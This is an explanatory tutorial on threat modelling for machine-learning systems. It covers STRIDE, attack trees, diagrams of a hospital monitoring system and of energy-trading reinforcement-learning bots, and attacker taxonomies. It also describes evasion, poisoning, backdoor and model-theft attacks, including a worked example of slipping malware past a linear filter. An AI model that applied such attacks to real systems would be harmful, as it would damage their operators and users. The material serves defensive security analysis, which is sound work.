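# Threat modelling for machine-learning systems: finding the attack surface and ruling out routes by assumption

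## What threat modelling is and what a learning system adds

Threat modelling is a structured way to work out how someone could attack a system and what to do about it, preferably while the design is still easy to change. The analyst describes the system, lists its targets (the parts an attacker might read, add to, alter or stop) and traces the routes by which an attacker could reach them. The attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker could make contact with those targets. Software engineers developed the practice for ordinary programs from the late 1990s onwards. Security researchers have since applied it to machine learning, where a system learns its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions.

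No team can address every route of attack, so much of threat modelling consists of ruling routes out. Teams do this by making assumptions about the attacker or the system, such as that the attacker has no access to the training data or that the model stops learning once it is deployed. Each exclusion is valid only while its assumption is true.

### Four questions

Many teams organise the work around four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer then at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains what each one covers:

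- "What are we working on?" calls for a description of the system, often a sketch on a whiteboard.
- "What can go wrong?" opens the search for threats, with or without a checklist.
- "What are we going to do about it?" covers every response that risk management allows: reduce the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else.
- "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did the team find threats, did it file and fix the bugs) and grew into a review of whether the work was effective and efficient.

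The wording of the questions varies. Many versions open with "What are we building?" Shostack advises against this wording because it draws in the whole system, including finished parts that are hardest to change. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, the last question is whether the team did a "good enough" job.

Threat modelling is untidy in practice. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, studied 20 projects that the Belgian security firm Toreon, where Heyman works, ran for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Toreon's experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project, with a standard deviation of 32 hours. A typical project began with a rough diagram and a lively group session, after which one expert filled the gaps alone. People overlooked parts of the system, and facilitators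 did not always record what participants said accurately. Yskout and colleagues therefore want teams to write down their assumptions as they make them and check later whether those assumptions hold. Without that record, anyone who updates the analysis has to redo most of it.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

To a cryptographer, "a network attacker" can be a complete threat model, while a product team will produce diagrams, a list of threats and a table of countermeasures. Shostack, in *Who Are “We”?*, treats the short answer as the older sense of the term and the documents as the later one. OWASP, which publishes guidance on application security, uses the later sense in its *Threat Modeling Project*, which defines a threat model as a structured representation of all the information that affects an application's security.

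Research papers on machine learning mostly use the short sense. Their "threat model" section describes what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, for instance that the attacker can alter a camera image slightly but has no access to the training data. That is enough for an experiment, since one successful attack is a result. Shostack points out that the people who build a system have a harder job because they have to secure all of it. An engineer who copies a paper's attacker into the record for a real system also copies the paper's assumptions about access, which nobody has checked against that system.

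### Diagrams, STRIDE and attack trees

A data flow diagram shows how data move through a system. A circle stands for a process (running code), two parallel lines for a data store, an arrow for a data flow and a rectangle for an outside party such as a person or another server. Threat modellers add a dotted line to mark each trust boundary, where data or commands pass between parties that trust each other differently.

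*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues in Microsoft's developer magazine, works through an example about an invented firm called Fabrikam. Its salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a server, where a process analyses the files and writes the results to a database. The trust boundary runs between the laptops and the server. The first diagram of this system showed data entering the database but nobody reading them. The customer had not mentioned any readers, and a designer might have called them out of scope, but anyone who reads the database can also leak it. The revised diagram adds a reader. It also reduces everything on the laptop side to plain rectangles, because an attacker there need not run Fabrikam's software or follow its protocol.

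The arrow from the analysis process to the database lies entirely inside the trust boundary. Hernan and colleagues give it less attention than the laptops' uploads but keep it on the list, although a strict theorist would remove it because everything inside the boundary is trusted. They keep it because the diagram suggests that the process and the database share a machine, which may be a mistake or not yet decided. If the database is on another machine, the arrow probably carries much the same risks as the uploads.

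Analysts often use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to find what can go wrong at each element. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it to Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*, published in an internal company journal. Each kind of threat breaks one property that a secure system should have, and Fabrikam supplies an example of each.

| Category | Property it breaks | Example at Fabrikam |
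|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A false server poses as the collection process and receives the sales files |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone adds a machine to the list of sales systems and feeds in false figures |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites earlier figures and plausibly denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A competitor reads the list of salespeople |
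| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An attacker makes the collection process run code of the attacker's own |

The categories overlap, and not every category applies to every kind of element. Deleting a salesperson from the list could count as tampering or as denial of service, and Hernan and colleagues advise readers not to worry about which. They are more concerned that a team can address every threat to every component and still be unable to prove that the assembled system is secure, because joining components often violates an assumption that one of them depended on. For example, a program that was not designed for the internet faces new threats once someone connects it.

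Beyer (2026), who works at a security firm and is promoting his own method, adds in *TRACE* that STRIDE leaves out who the actor is and whether the actor had permission. This objection matters especially for learning systems, where a person who is allowed to submit inputs can submit a harmful one.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and works down. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) lists Weiss's earlier threat trees as the first of their kind, but the standard account is Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999). In his example, a burglar can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging a faulty installation beforehand. These are OR branches because any one is enough. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node because the burglar must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination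 during it.

The analyst then marks each of the lowest steps as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's made-up figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person enough to push the bribe up to $80,000, the cost of the goal rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can use threats instead.

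Labelling one step "impossible" rules out an entire AND branch, so if the label is wrong, the branch may still be open to an attacker. Schneier recommends using the tree to list a system's security assumptions. For the e-mail encryption program PGP, one assumption might be that nobody could successfully bribe the programmers. A tree does little to suggest goals that the analyst has not thought of, so Beyer uses STRIDE to find threats and trees to examine the worst of them in depth.

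### What changes when the system learns

A machine-learning system is still software on servers, so the ordinary threats apply. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, trace the additional exposure to the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. They divide the life cycle into a training stage, when an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters to fit data, and a deployment stage, when the finished model handles new inputs.

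A data store in a conventional program holds material for the code to process, but a training set also determines what the model will do. Anyone who can write to the training set can therefore change the system's behaviour without changing the code, so it belongs on the diagram, together with its sources and any trust boundary between them. Shostack made this point in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) when discussing Microsoft's guidance for machine learning. The guidance told teams to ask whether they were training on inputs from users, and he thought this amounted to asking whether they had included the training data in their diagram.

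An attacker can also mislead a trained model whose software has no fault to repair. Slight changes to an image, chosen for their effect on the model, can make it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptographers can sometimes give. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work.

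Shostack's post examines one such case, in which noise added to an X-ray image turns a normal reading into an abnormal one. Microsoft's documents had classed the attack as needing no special privileges. Shostack disagreed after sketching the system, because the diagram showed that an attacker who has altered a copy of the X-ray still needs permission to write it back to the clinical image store. He conceded that he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover this kind of attack without special training. It falls under STRIDE's "Tampering" category, but to find it an analyst must already know that a little noise can reverse a model's answer.

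Retraining blurs the line between training and use, because inputs to the deployed model become training data. *The Faults in Our π*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) gives the example of an online spam filter. An adversary deliberately labels spam as harmless, and the filter gets worse when the operator retrains it on the new data. In *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack draws a similar path from Twitter users to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that absorbed racist text. He doubts that his sketch is accurate, since Microsoft did not retrain a full model after every message, but he wanted to show that a check on data quality was missing between the public and the model.

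### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a system normally learns from the feedback its own behaviour produces. The learner, called the agent, acts in an environment. For example, an agent that runs the traffic lights at a junction receives an observation at each step (the length of each queue, from road sensors) and chooses an action (which lights turn green). The traffic then moves, and the agent receives a reward, a number that might fall with every waiting car. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

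The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected return, R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. A false reward at one junction state therefore distorts the estimate for that state, and later updates pass the error back to the states that lead there.

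The loop also changes what normal training data look like. Behzadan and Munir observe that supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, generally draws them from a fixed distribution, so poisoned examples shift that distribution. A reinforcement-learning agent's data shift even without an attack, because every change of policy leads the agent into different situations. Behzadan and Munir also point out that an attacker who perturbs a vehicle's sensor input can force a provably safe agent into a collision, so a safety proof for the policy is not enough.

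Four kinds of attack recur in this literature:

- Evasion changes what a trained model receives so that it answers or acts wrongly.
- Poisoning changes what a model learns from so that the trained model is faulty.
- A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants in training and that shows only when a chosen trigger appears.
- Model theft, or model extraction, uses a model's inputs and outputs to estimate its parameters or build a working copy.

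One attack can prepare for another. Inputs that fool a copy of a model often fool the original too, so a black-box attacker, who starts with no view of the system's internal workings, can build a replica and develop evasion attacks on it. A backdoor is usually an AND node in an attack tree, because the attacker must both corrupt the training data and later present the trigger to the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. They also record attacks through the source code of the learning algorithm, particularly where the developer has outsourced the training. Securing the training data does not prevent an attack through the contractor's code.

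## Drawing the system and listing its targets

An analyst is likely to consider an attack through a contractor's code only if the contractor is on the diagram, so drawing the system comes first. Hernan and colleagues accept any notation, including the UML diagrams that software designers use, provided the analyst splits the system into parts and checks each part against the threats that apply to it. The procedure has four steps:

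1. Draw the components and the data flowing between them, for training as well as everyday use.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. List the targets: every process, data store and flow, and every outside party the system relies on.
4. Ask what an attacker could do to each target.

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen have the analyst write down security assumptions while drawing the system, such as whether an attacker could eavesdrop on a connection. The fourth step depends on these assumptions because they determine which threats apply.

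### A hospital's diagram

*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a 2025 case study by Jaal and Bahsi, applies the procedure to a system that monitors patients at home. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A controller gathers the readings, and a phone app passes them to the hospital's central system. The central system sends patient data to a model and gets back a prediction to help the medical staff.

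On the training side, the same central system supplies raw data to a process that cleans and labels them. The labelled data go to a training process, and the trained model goes to a second process for tuning. A registry stores each version of the tuned model, and a monitoring process checks the model's accuracy from time to time.

The choice of symbol affects which threats the analyst looks for. Jaal and Bahsi draw the registry as a data store because it answers queries as a database does. They criticise an earlier study of mobile health systems that drew the whole model as one external entity, the symbol for an outside party. On the usual STRIDE chart, the only threats to an external entity are that an attacker impersonates it or that it denies what it did. An analyst who follows the chart would never ask whether someone could alter or copy the model.

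Jaal and Bahsi draw six trust boundaries, three of them around the machine-learning parts of the system: data preparation, model development and the model in operation. Labelled data cross from data preparation to model development. Jaal and Bahsi keep this flow on the list of targets because different teams may handle the data on each side and a poisoner would want to reach the data. They remove the flow of the trained model from training to tuning, which stays inside one boundary, because they assume the organisation's own procedures protect it.

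### STRIDE per element and the threat explosion

The analyst next works through the diagram and looks up which STRIDE categories apply to each kind of element. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) calls this "STRIDE per element" and presents it as a technique that non-experts can use.

| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Total |
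|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | 2 |
| Data flow | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Data store | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 3 |
| Process | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 |

The hospital's diagram has 2 external entities (patients and medical staff), 10 processes, 2 data stores and 25 data flows. The chart therefore gives (2 × 2) + (10 × 6) + (2 × 3) + (25 × 3) = 145 element-category pairs. Jaal and Bahsi also apply repudiation to data stores, which would raise the total to 147.

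Each pair can lead to several concrete threats. According to Scandariato and colleagues, the standard reference book on STRIDE catalogues 12 threat trees, which list different ways to carry out each kind of threat. If every pair at the hospital led to five concrete threats, the team would have 725 to sort through. Van Landuyt, a researcher at KU Leuven, uses the term "threat explosion" for when systematic listing produces more threats than a team can reasonably consider, rank and document. An early Microsoft prototype generated the list automatically, and users then had to prune it based on their assumptions. Its replacement showed only which categories applied to which element.

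A more detailed diagram makes the list longer. Jaal and Bahsi split model development into training and tuning, which added one process and one flow to the diagram and nine pairs to the list. The split also let them record that separate teams may do the two jobs.

Analysts can shorten the list in several ways. A variant called STRIDE per interaction covers only the flows that cross a trust boundary, which suits large systems. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) concentrates on first-order threats. An attacker who already fully controls a machine can tamper with many files on it, and listing each one would tell the team little.

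In the machine-learning part of the hospital's system, 4 processes, 1 data store and 9 flows give 24 + 3 + 27 = 54 pairs. Three of the flows stay inside a boundary, and removing their nine pairs leaves 45. Jaal and Bahsi report only 18 threats: 10 to flows, 3 to the data store and 5 to processes. Some of the reduction comes from merging, since one entry on confidentiality covers three flows. They published only some of the 18, so readers cannot tell which of the remaining pairs they considered and dismissed.

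Jaal and Bahsi asked four experts from their own professional networks to review the result. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but two raised insiders or rogue employees and a third raised backdoors. An analysis can be incomplete even when the chart is full. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, students using STRIDE overlooked many threats.

### Extending the method to machine learning

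Data flow diagrams have only five types of element, counting the trust boundary. Sion, Yskout and colleagues argue in *Security Threat Modeling* that this simplicity makes the diagrams easier to adopt but has significant drawbacks. For a learning system, one drawback is that a training set gets the same symbol as an ordinary customer database. Several groups have added lists, questions or extra elements to deal with such gaps.

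Microsoft's guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), concentrates on suppliers. It tells teams to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider, and to ask, "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" In one example, a company trains its models on oil-futures data from a well-known website, and an attacker breaks into the website and changes the figures. A diagram that starts at the company's database would not include this attack, because it happens outside the company's own systems.

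Marshall and colleagues also consider customers who misuse their valid access, such as a partner who builds a deepfake service on top of a facial-recognition model. The other extensions barely cover this. For each of 11 threats, Marshall and colleagues name parallels from ordinary security, which help security engineers and data scientists discuss the threat. For instance, they compare a backdoor planted by a contractor hired to train the model to a compromised software-update mechanism. Their guidance gives no procedure for drawing the system, so a team still needs a method for that.

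Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, include a model supplier in their diagram of a pedestrian-detection system for self-driving cars. One of the diagram's two external entities supplies images, and the other supplies pretrained models, which another organisation has trained on general data. The diagram also has 4 processes, 7 flows and 3 data stores, so the standard chart would give 58 pairs of element and threat category. Zhang and colleagues instead rate all six STRIDE categories for all 16 elements, which makes 96 pairs.

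They rate only six of the 96 pairs as highly likely, and two of those six are not on the standard chart: tampering with the source of the images and spoofing on the flow that carries them in. Rating tampering for an outside party is useful with pretrained models, because a genuine supplier might unknowingly deliver a model that someone has altered. An analyst using the standard chart would ask only whether the supplier was an impostor or might deny having sent the model. The wider chart requires 38 more judgements, and the ratings come from the team's discussion, not measured attack rates.

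*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, covers how a model is made in more detail. It divides a generic system into nine parts: raw data, dataset assembly, datasets, learning algorithm, evaluation, inputs, model, inference algorithm (the procedure that runs the trained model) and outputs. It lists 78 risks, most of which belong to one of these parts. For example, a malicious labeller could count every tank in a satellite photograph as two. Someone who influences how the data are split between training and testing could stop the test from detecting a fault. An attacker could also wait until after evaluation to change a setting, such as the one that controls how random a model's output is.

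These last two threats are easy to overlook on a diagram with a single box for "training". The Berryville list also includes ordinary engineering failures, such as a model that memorises its training data, since attackers can exploit those too. McGraw and colleagues mostly ignore attacks on the surrounding infrastructure, which the hospital study covers. In *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack notes that the list does not examine data flows and says it mixes things an attacker might do with the consequences of an attack. He calls it "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". A team can use it as a reference but still has to work out which entries apply to its own system. The institute (BIML) published a version for large language models in January 2024.

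*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) starts from how each part of a system could fail. Its method, STRIDE-AI, uses failure mode and effects analysis from safety engineering. The team lists the assets produced at each stage of the life cycle, from raw data to the maintained model. For each asset, they write down what it should do, what it must not do and how it could fail. They then link each failure to a security property, and that property to a STRIDE category.

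Mauri and Damiani apply the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign the sensor data and send it to the energy company. The company labels the data and passes it to an outside analytics platform, which trains the model. An attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false records or changing the labels on real ones. Mauri and Damiani delete the branch for false records from their threat tree because the devices sign the data, but they keep the branch for changed labels because the company adds the labels after the data is signed.

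An analyst who wrote "the training data are signed" beside the flow could easily have deleted both branches. Even the first deletion is less certain than it looks on the tree. When Mauri and Damiani later rank the threats, they describe adding false records only as harder than changing labels, not as impossible.

Thinking about failure also helps identify attacks that leave the model's answers correct. In Mauri and Damiani's example, someone with access to the platform could force the solar model to run on a CPU instead of a GPU. This doubles the response time, so the predictions are out of date when they arrive.

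The hospital study puts conventional and machine-learning threats on the same diagram, which is an advantage over lists of attacks on models. An eavesdropper who records patient data on its way to the model breaches confidentiality and can also use the recorded queries and predictions to prepare an evasion attack. Jaal and Bahsi also include the flow of reference data to the monitoring process. An attacker who corrupts that data could disrupt the accuracy checks without touching the model.

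Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis further into the model's deployment. They assign security duties to eight roles, from the business owner to a specialist security engineer, and plan for an attacker who deliberately shifts the data slowly. When monitoring detects a change, the team checks the new data for poisoning before retraining, and it keeps earlier versions of the model in case it has to go back to one.

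None of these extensions covers reinforcement learning in much depth. McGraw and colleagues say that their attack categories carry over to it easily, and Marshall and colleagues include one question about using it on uncurated public content. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) presents a newer framework with the same name as Mauri and Damiani's method, but it concentrates on language models and does not yet cover reinforcement learning.

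### Bots that trade energy

A reinforcement-learning system needs more on its diagram because the agent learns by acting. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes an analysis of FLEXIMAREX, a prototype energy market, by Samuel Marchal of the security firm F-Secure. Participants in the market, from single households to energy companies, trade promises to use or supply a set amount of energy at a set time.

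Each participant has a trading bot. The bot receives prices and offers from the marketplace, and a control module at the participant's site reports how much energy the site produces, uses and stores. The bot then buys, sells or holds. A bot that learned from scratch on the live market would place many bad orders and lose its owner money, so the developers planned to train the bots on simulators and historical data first. Customers would subscribe to the trained bots and run them at home or in the cloud, and the bots would keep learning as they traded.

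Patel lists five goals that an attacker might have:

1. Move prices for profit, by tricking bots into buying at high prices or selling at low ones.
2. Hold a participant to ransom, by making the bot keep energy until the batteries are full and new production goes to waste.
3. Damage an energy provider, by making its bots place so many buy orders at once that it cannot meet the demand.
4. Black out a region, by making consumers' bots demand more energy than the providers can supply.
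5. Steal a trading algorithm, by collecting a bot's responses to many inputs and training a copy on them.

A single manipulated bot may be enough for the first two goals, but the third and fourth require many. Theft does not require the attacker to change any bot's behaviour.

Patel describes the system in enough detail to draw a small run-time diagram. It has three processes (the bot, the control module and the marketplace) and three main flows (site data and market data into the bot, and orders out of it). The STRIDE chart gives 27 pairs of element and threat, 18 for the processes and 9 for the flows. Two of these pairs, tampering with the site data and tampering with the market data, cover the evasion attacks that Patel proposes for the first four goals. An attacker can mislead one bot by falsifying the data from its control module. Breaking into hundreds of homes would be difficult, so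 an attacker who needs to mislead many bots would do better to falsify the market data that all of them receive.

Patel leaves out attacks on software, hardware and communications to concentrate on the learning algorithm. Yet each of these evasion attacks begins with such an attack, because the attacker must first compromise the control module, the marketplace or a channel to the bot. On an attack tree, evasion would be an AND node whose two branches are gaining access to the data and finding false values that mislead the bot. Patel analyses the second branch and mostly assumes the first. The analysis therefore shows what false data could make a bot do, but gives little idea of how hard it would be to deliver that data.

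Leaving communications out of the diagram also hides simpler attacks. An attacker can fill the owner's batteries by blocking a bot's sell orders instead of misleading the bot, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. On the STRIDE chart, this is denial of service against the outgoing flow. The diagram should also have an arrow from other participants to the marketplace, because a trader might be able to influence the prices that the bots see just by placing ordinary orders.

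During training, the attacker has different targets. The bots depend on public software libraries, including TensorFlow, and someone who alters a library can change how the bots learn. Developers often build simulators from public collections such as OpenAI Gym, so an attacker might alter the simulated market or the way it calculates rewards. An attacker who breaks into the training computers could make any of these changes and also copy the finished bot, which achieves the fifth goal without any queries.

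A fault introduced at this stage could reach every customer who subscribes to the same bot. Patel therefore gives priority to securing what most bots share: market data, training libraries, the simulation environment and the systems that run the bots.

Patel says the same attacks apply when a deployed bot retrains, but the diagram changes because the live market and the control module replace the simulator as sources of training data. False market data could then cause a bad order immediately and teach the bot to make similar orders later. Patel reports no experiment on a working bot, so the analysis identifies possible attack routes but does not measure how well they work.

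### Parts that go missing

The examples above suggest checking for five parts before calling a diagram finished. There are too few examples to show how often teams forget each part, but omitting any of them leaves a visible gap.

| Missing part | How the omission shows on the diagram | Attack it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers | Raw data enter a process and labelled data leave it, but nobody supplies labels | Someone enters false labels |
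| Pretrained models | A model appears with no supplier and no training data behind it | The supplied model contains a backdoor |
| Libraries | The training process receives data but no code from outside | An altered library changes how the model learns |
| Simulators | A trained agent appears with no source for its observations and rewards | An altered simulator teaches the wrong behaviour |
| Retraining loop | The model changes after release, but no arrow leads back to training | Inputs to the deployed model become poisoned training data |

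The first gap is in the hospital's diagram, which leaves out the experts who label data interactively. Jaal and Bahsi acknowledge that these experts create additional attack surfaces, but omit them to keep the case simple. Their single process for preparing data includes labelling, so an analyst would still consider tampering there, but not who the labellers are or whether the hospital should trust them. In the solar-power case, Mauri and Damiani could tell that signatures would not prevent label changes only because they knew at which step the company added the labels.

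Jaal and Bahsi leave out pretrained models for a different reason. They assume that the hospital builds everything itself, and say that bought products and cloud services need separate studies. This limit is reasonable as long as the assumption is true. If a data scientist later starts from a downloaded model, the diagram needs a new external entity and a new flow across a boundary.

Libraries are easy to miss because a data flow diagram shows data moving between programs but seldom where the programs came from. For example, neither external entity in Zhang and colleagues' pedestrian-detection system supplies code. Mauri and Damiani, however, count the training library as an asset. It needs integrity and authenticity, meaning that nobody has tampered with it, and availability, so that training or prediction finishes on time.

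Simulators do not fit well into diagrams designed for fixed datasets. An analyst could place a simulator under "raw data in the world" in the Berryville diagram, but simulators also respond to an agent's actions and often calculate its reward. Drawing the simulator as a process gives the analyst six categories to check and separate flows for observations, actions and rewards. Some agents get their rewards from a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task, which also needs its own place on the diagram.

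The retraining loop may be the hardest part to see, because some of it can lie outside the organisation. McGraw and colleagues recount that Google Translate once learned from its own translations, which people had published on the web and Google had then collected as training data. To show that loop, an analyst would have to draw an arrow from the system's output to the public web and another from the web to the raw data. In the hospital's diagram, the monitoring process can detect that the model has become less accurate, but no flow shows what happens next. If staff then retrain the model on recent patient data, the sensors in patients' homes are also part of the training system.

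## Describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and access

A diagram shows where someone could interfere with a system, but the danger at each point depends on who can reach it. The sensors in patients' homes matter much more to an attacker who can tamper with them while the hospital collects data for retraining than to one who can only query the finished model. Analysts therefore describe the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, time of access and budget.

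### The parts of an attacker description

Most schemes sort goals by the security property the attacker wants to break. An attack on integrity makes the system give a wrong output, an attack on availability stops it from doing useful work, and an attack on privacy reveals the training data or the model itself. Availability can suffer even when every answer is correct. For example, Vassilev and colleagues count attacks that use ordinary queries to drive up a model's running time or energy use as availability attacks.

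An attacker has more possible goals when the target is an agent that acts over time. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues surveyed 86 studies in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and listed goals such as lowering the agent's total reward, forcing it into a particular state, teaching it a particular policy and copying the model. Making a self-driving car stop at a chosen junction is usually harder than lowering its reward, because it requires control over a sequence of the car's actions, whereas almost any bad driving lowers the reward.

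An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. As Vassilev and colleagues define the terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the model's architecture and any defences. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings, but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, so the term means little without a list of what the attacker knows. "Black-box" also needs detail, because some black-box attackers see the model's confidence in each answer, some see only the answer, and some see no output.

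Access means what the attacker can read, add or alter. It overlaps with knowledge, since anyone who can read the training data also knows it. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the test data and the source code. The fifth is the ability to send queries. The sixth, a "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. Someone who falsified readings at one of the solar power stations that Mauri and Damiani describe would face this limit, because the energy company adds the labels later.

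The time of access changes what each kind of access is worth. For the energy-trading bots, the possibilities include:

| Access | During training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy the historical market data | Watch how a bot responds to prices |
| Add | Contribute false records to a public data source | Place ordinary orders that move the prices bots see |
| Alter | Change the rewards in the simulator | Falsify the reports from a control module |

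Budget covers anything the attacker has a limited amount of, including queries, poisoned examples, money, skill and time. Somebody could check each claim in a full description such as this one: a rival trader wants one bot to buy at high prices, knows which public library its developers used, can place orders on the live market but cannot alter the bot's other data, and can afford to lose €50,000.

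### From three axes to the NIST taxonomy

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) introduced the main early scheme, which classifies attacks along three axes with two options each, giving eight kinds of attack. The first axis, influence, separates "causative" attacks, which change what the model learns, from "exploratory" attacks, which work on a model that has already learned. The second separates targeted attacks from indiscriminate ones, and the third separates violations of integrity from violations of availability.

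By 2011, the third axis also included privacy. Huang and colleagues published this version, which *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises. It has twelve kinds of attack but no axis for how much the attacker knows, so two attackers can fall into the same category even if one has the model's parameters and the other has never seen its output.

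In their 2018 review, *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and then derive the best attack that such a person could carry out. They divide knowledge into the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, so an analyst can state which of these a grey-box attacker knows. Both men also co-wrote the survey by Demontis and colleagues, which applies the same three headings to reinforcement learning.

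The 2025 edition of the NIST taxonomy still classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and now also by life-cycle stage and type of AI system. It also gives supply-chain attacks their own category. For generative AI, it adds a fourth kind of violation, misuse, in which a user bypasses the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. According to Finadium's *NIST finalizes guidelines for adversarial attacks on AI systems*, NIST updated and restructured the generative AI section after the January 2024 version.

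The taxonomy still leaves gaps for an analyst to fill. It has no dimension for budget, and it sorts systems into predictive and generative AI, with no separate branch for agents that learn by acting. Vassilev and colleagues also leave attacks on the underlying computers and networks to ordinary security taxonomies, so an analyst would need one of those to classify the eavesdropper in the hospital study.

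### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Researchers usually write an evasion attack as a search for the most damaging change within a limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to g(δ) ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y the correct answer, f the model and δ the attacker's change. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. g measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. L represents the attacker's goal, the limit on δ represents their access and part of their budget, and their knowledge determines how well they can solve the problem.

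For images, g is often the largest change to any single value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, each from 0 to 255. With ε set at 8, the attacker can change every value by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the full range.

A made-up malware filter shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing the model. Suppose the filter reads 1,000 features of a file, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds the results and blocks the file if the total is above zero. The attacker's file scores 3, and the attacker can shift each feature by at most 0.05. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can lower the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 on each feature, or 5 in total, so the file scores −2 and gets through. An attacker who chooses the directions at random will typically move the score by only about 0.16, because most of the shifts cancel out.

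Queries can replace this knowledge. If the filter reports its exact score, the attacker can submit the original file, change one feature at a time and learn all 1,000 signs in 1,001 queries. With only 100 queries, the same method would lower the score by about half a point, and the filter would still block the file.

In a large model, the gradient of the loss indicates which way to push each input value. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the input back inside the limit after each one. Attackers without the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from queries, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

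The limit on an attacker's changes has to match what a person could really do. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, a 2022 case study on Windows malware, points out that an attacker must be able to build any change to the features into a real program. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar problem with network traffic, where methods designed for images produce inputs that could not occur.

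An attacker of a reinforcement-learning agent can choose a change δₜ at every step t to try to minimise the agent's expected return, subject to g(δₜ) ≤ ε. A traffic-light agent that decides every five seconds makes 720 decisions an hour. The limit on each change does not restrict how many of those decisions the attacker can interfere with, so the description needs a separate limit on that number.

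### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A poisoner has to choose the data before the developer trains the model on them, so the formula has one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L(V; w\*) over P, where w\* minimises L(C ∪ P; w) over w, subject to |P| ≤ ε(|C| + |P|)

C is the clean training data and P is the poisoned data. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the parameters w\* that fit both sets. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses P so that the trained model does badly on V, a set of examples the attacker cares about. Solving the outer problem exactly could mean training a new model for every candidate P, so attackers generally use approximations. For a backdoor, the outer goal has two parts, one for inputs with the trigger and one for inputs without it.

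The last part of the formula caps the poisoned share of the training set. With ε at 0.1 per cent, an attacker could corrupt 1,000 examples in a training set of one million, or add 1,001 examples to one million clean ones. Those 1,000 corrupted examples could make up a tenth of a class that has only 10,000 examples, so an analyst should state which total the percentage refers to.

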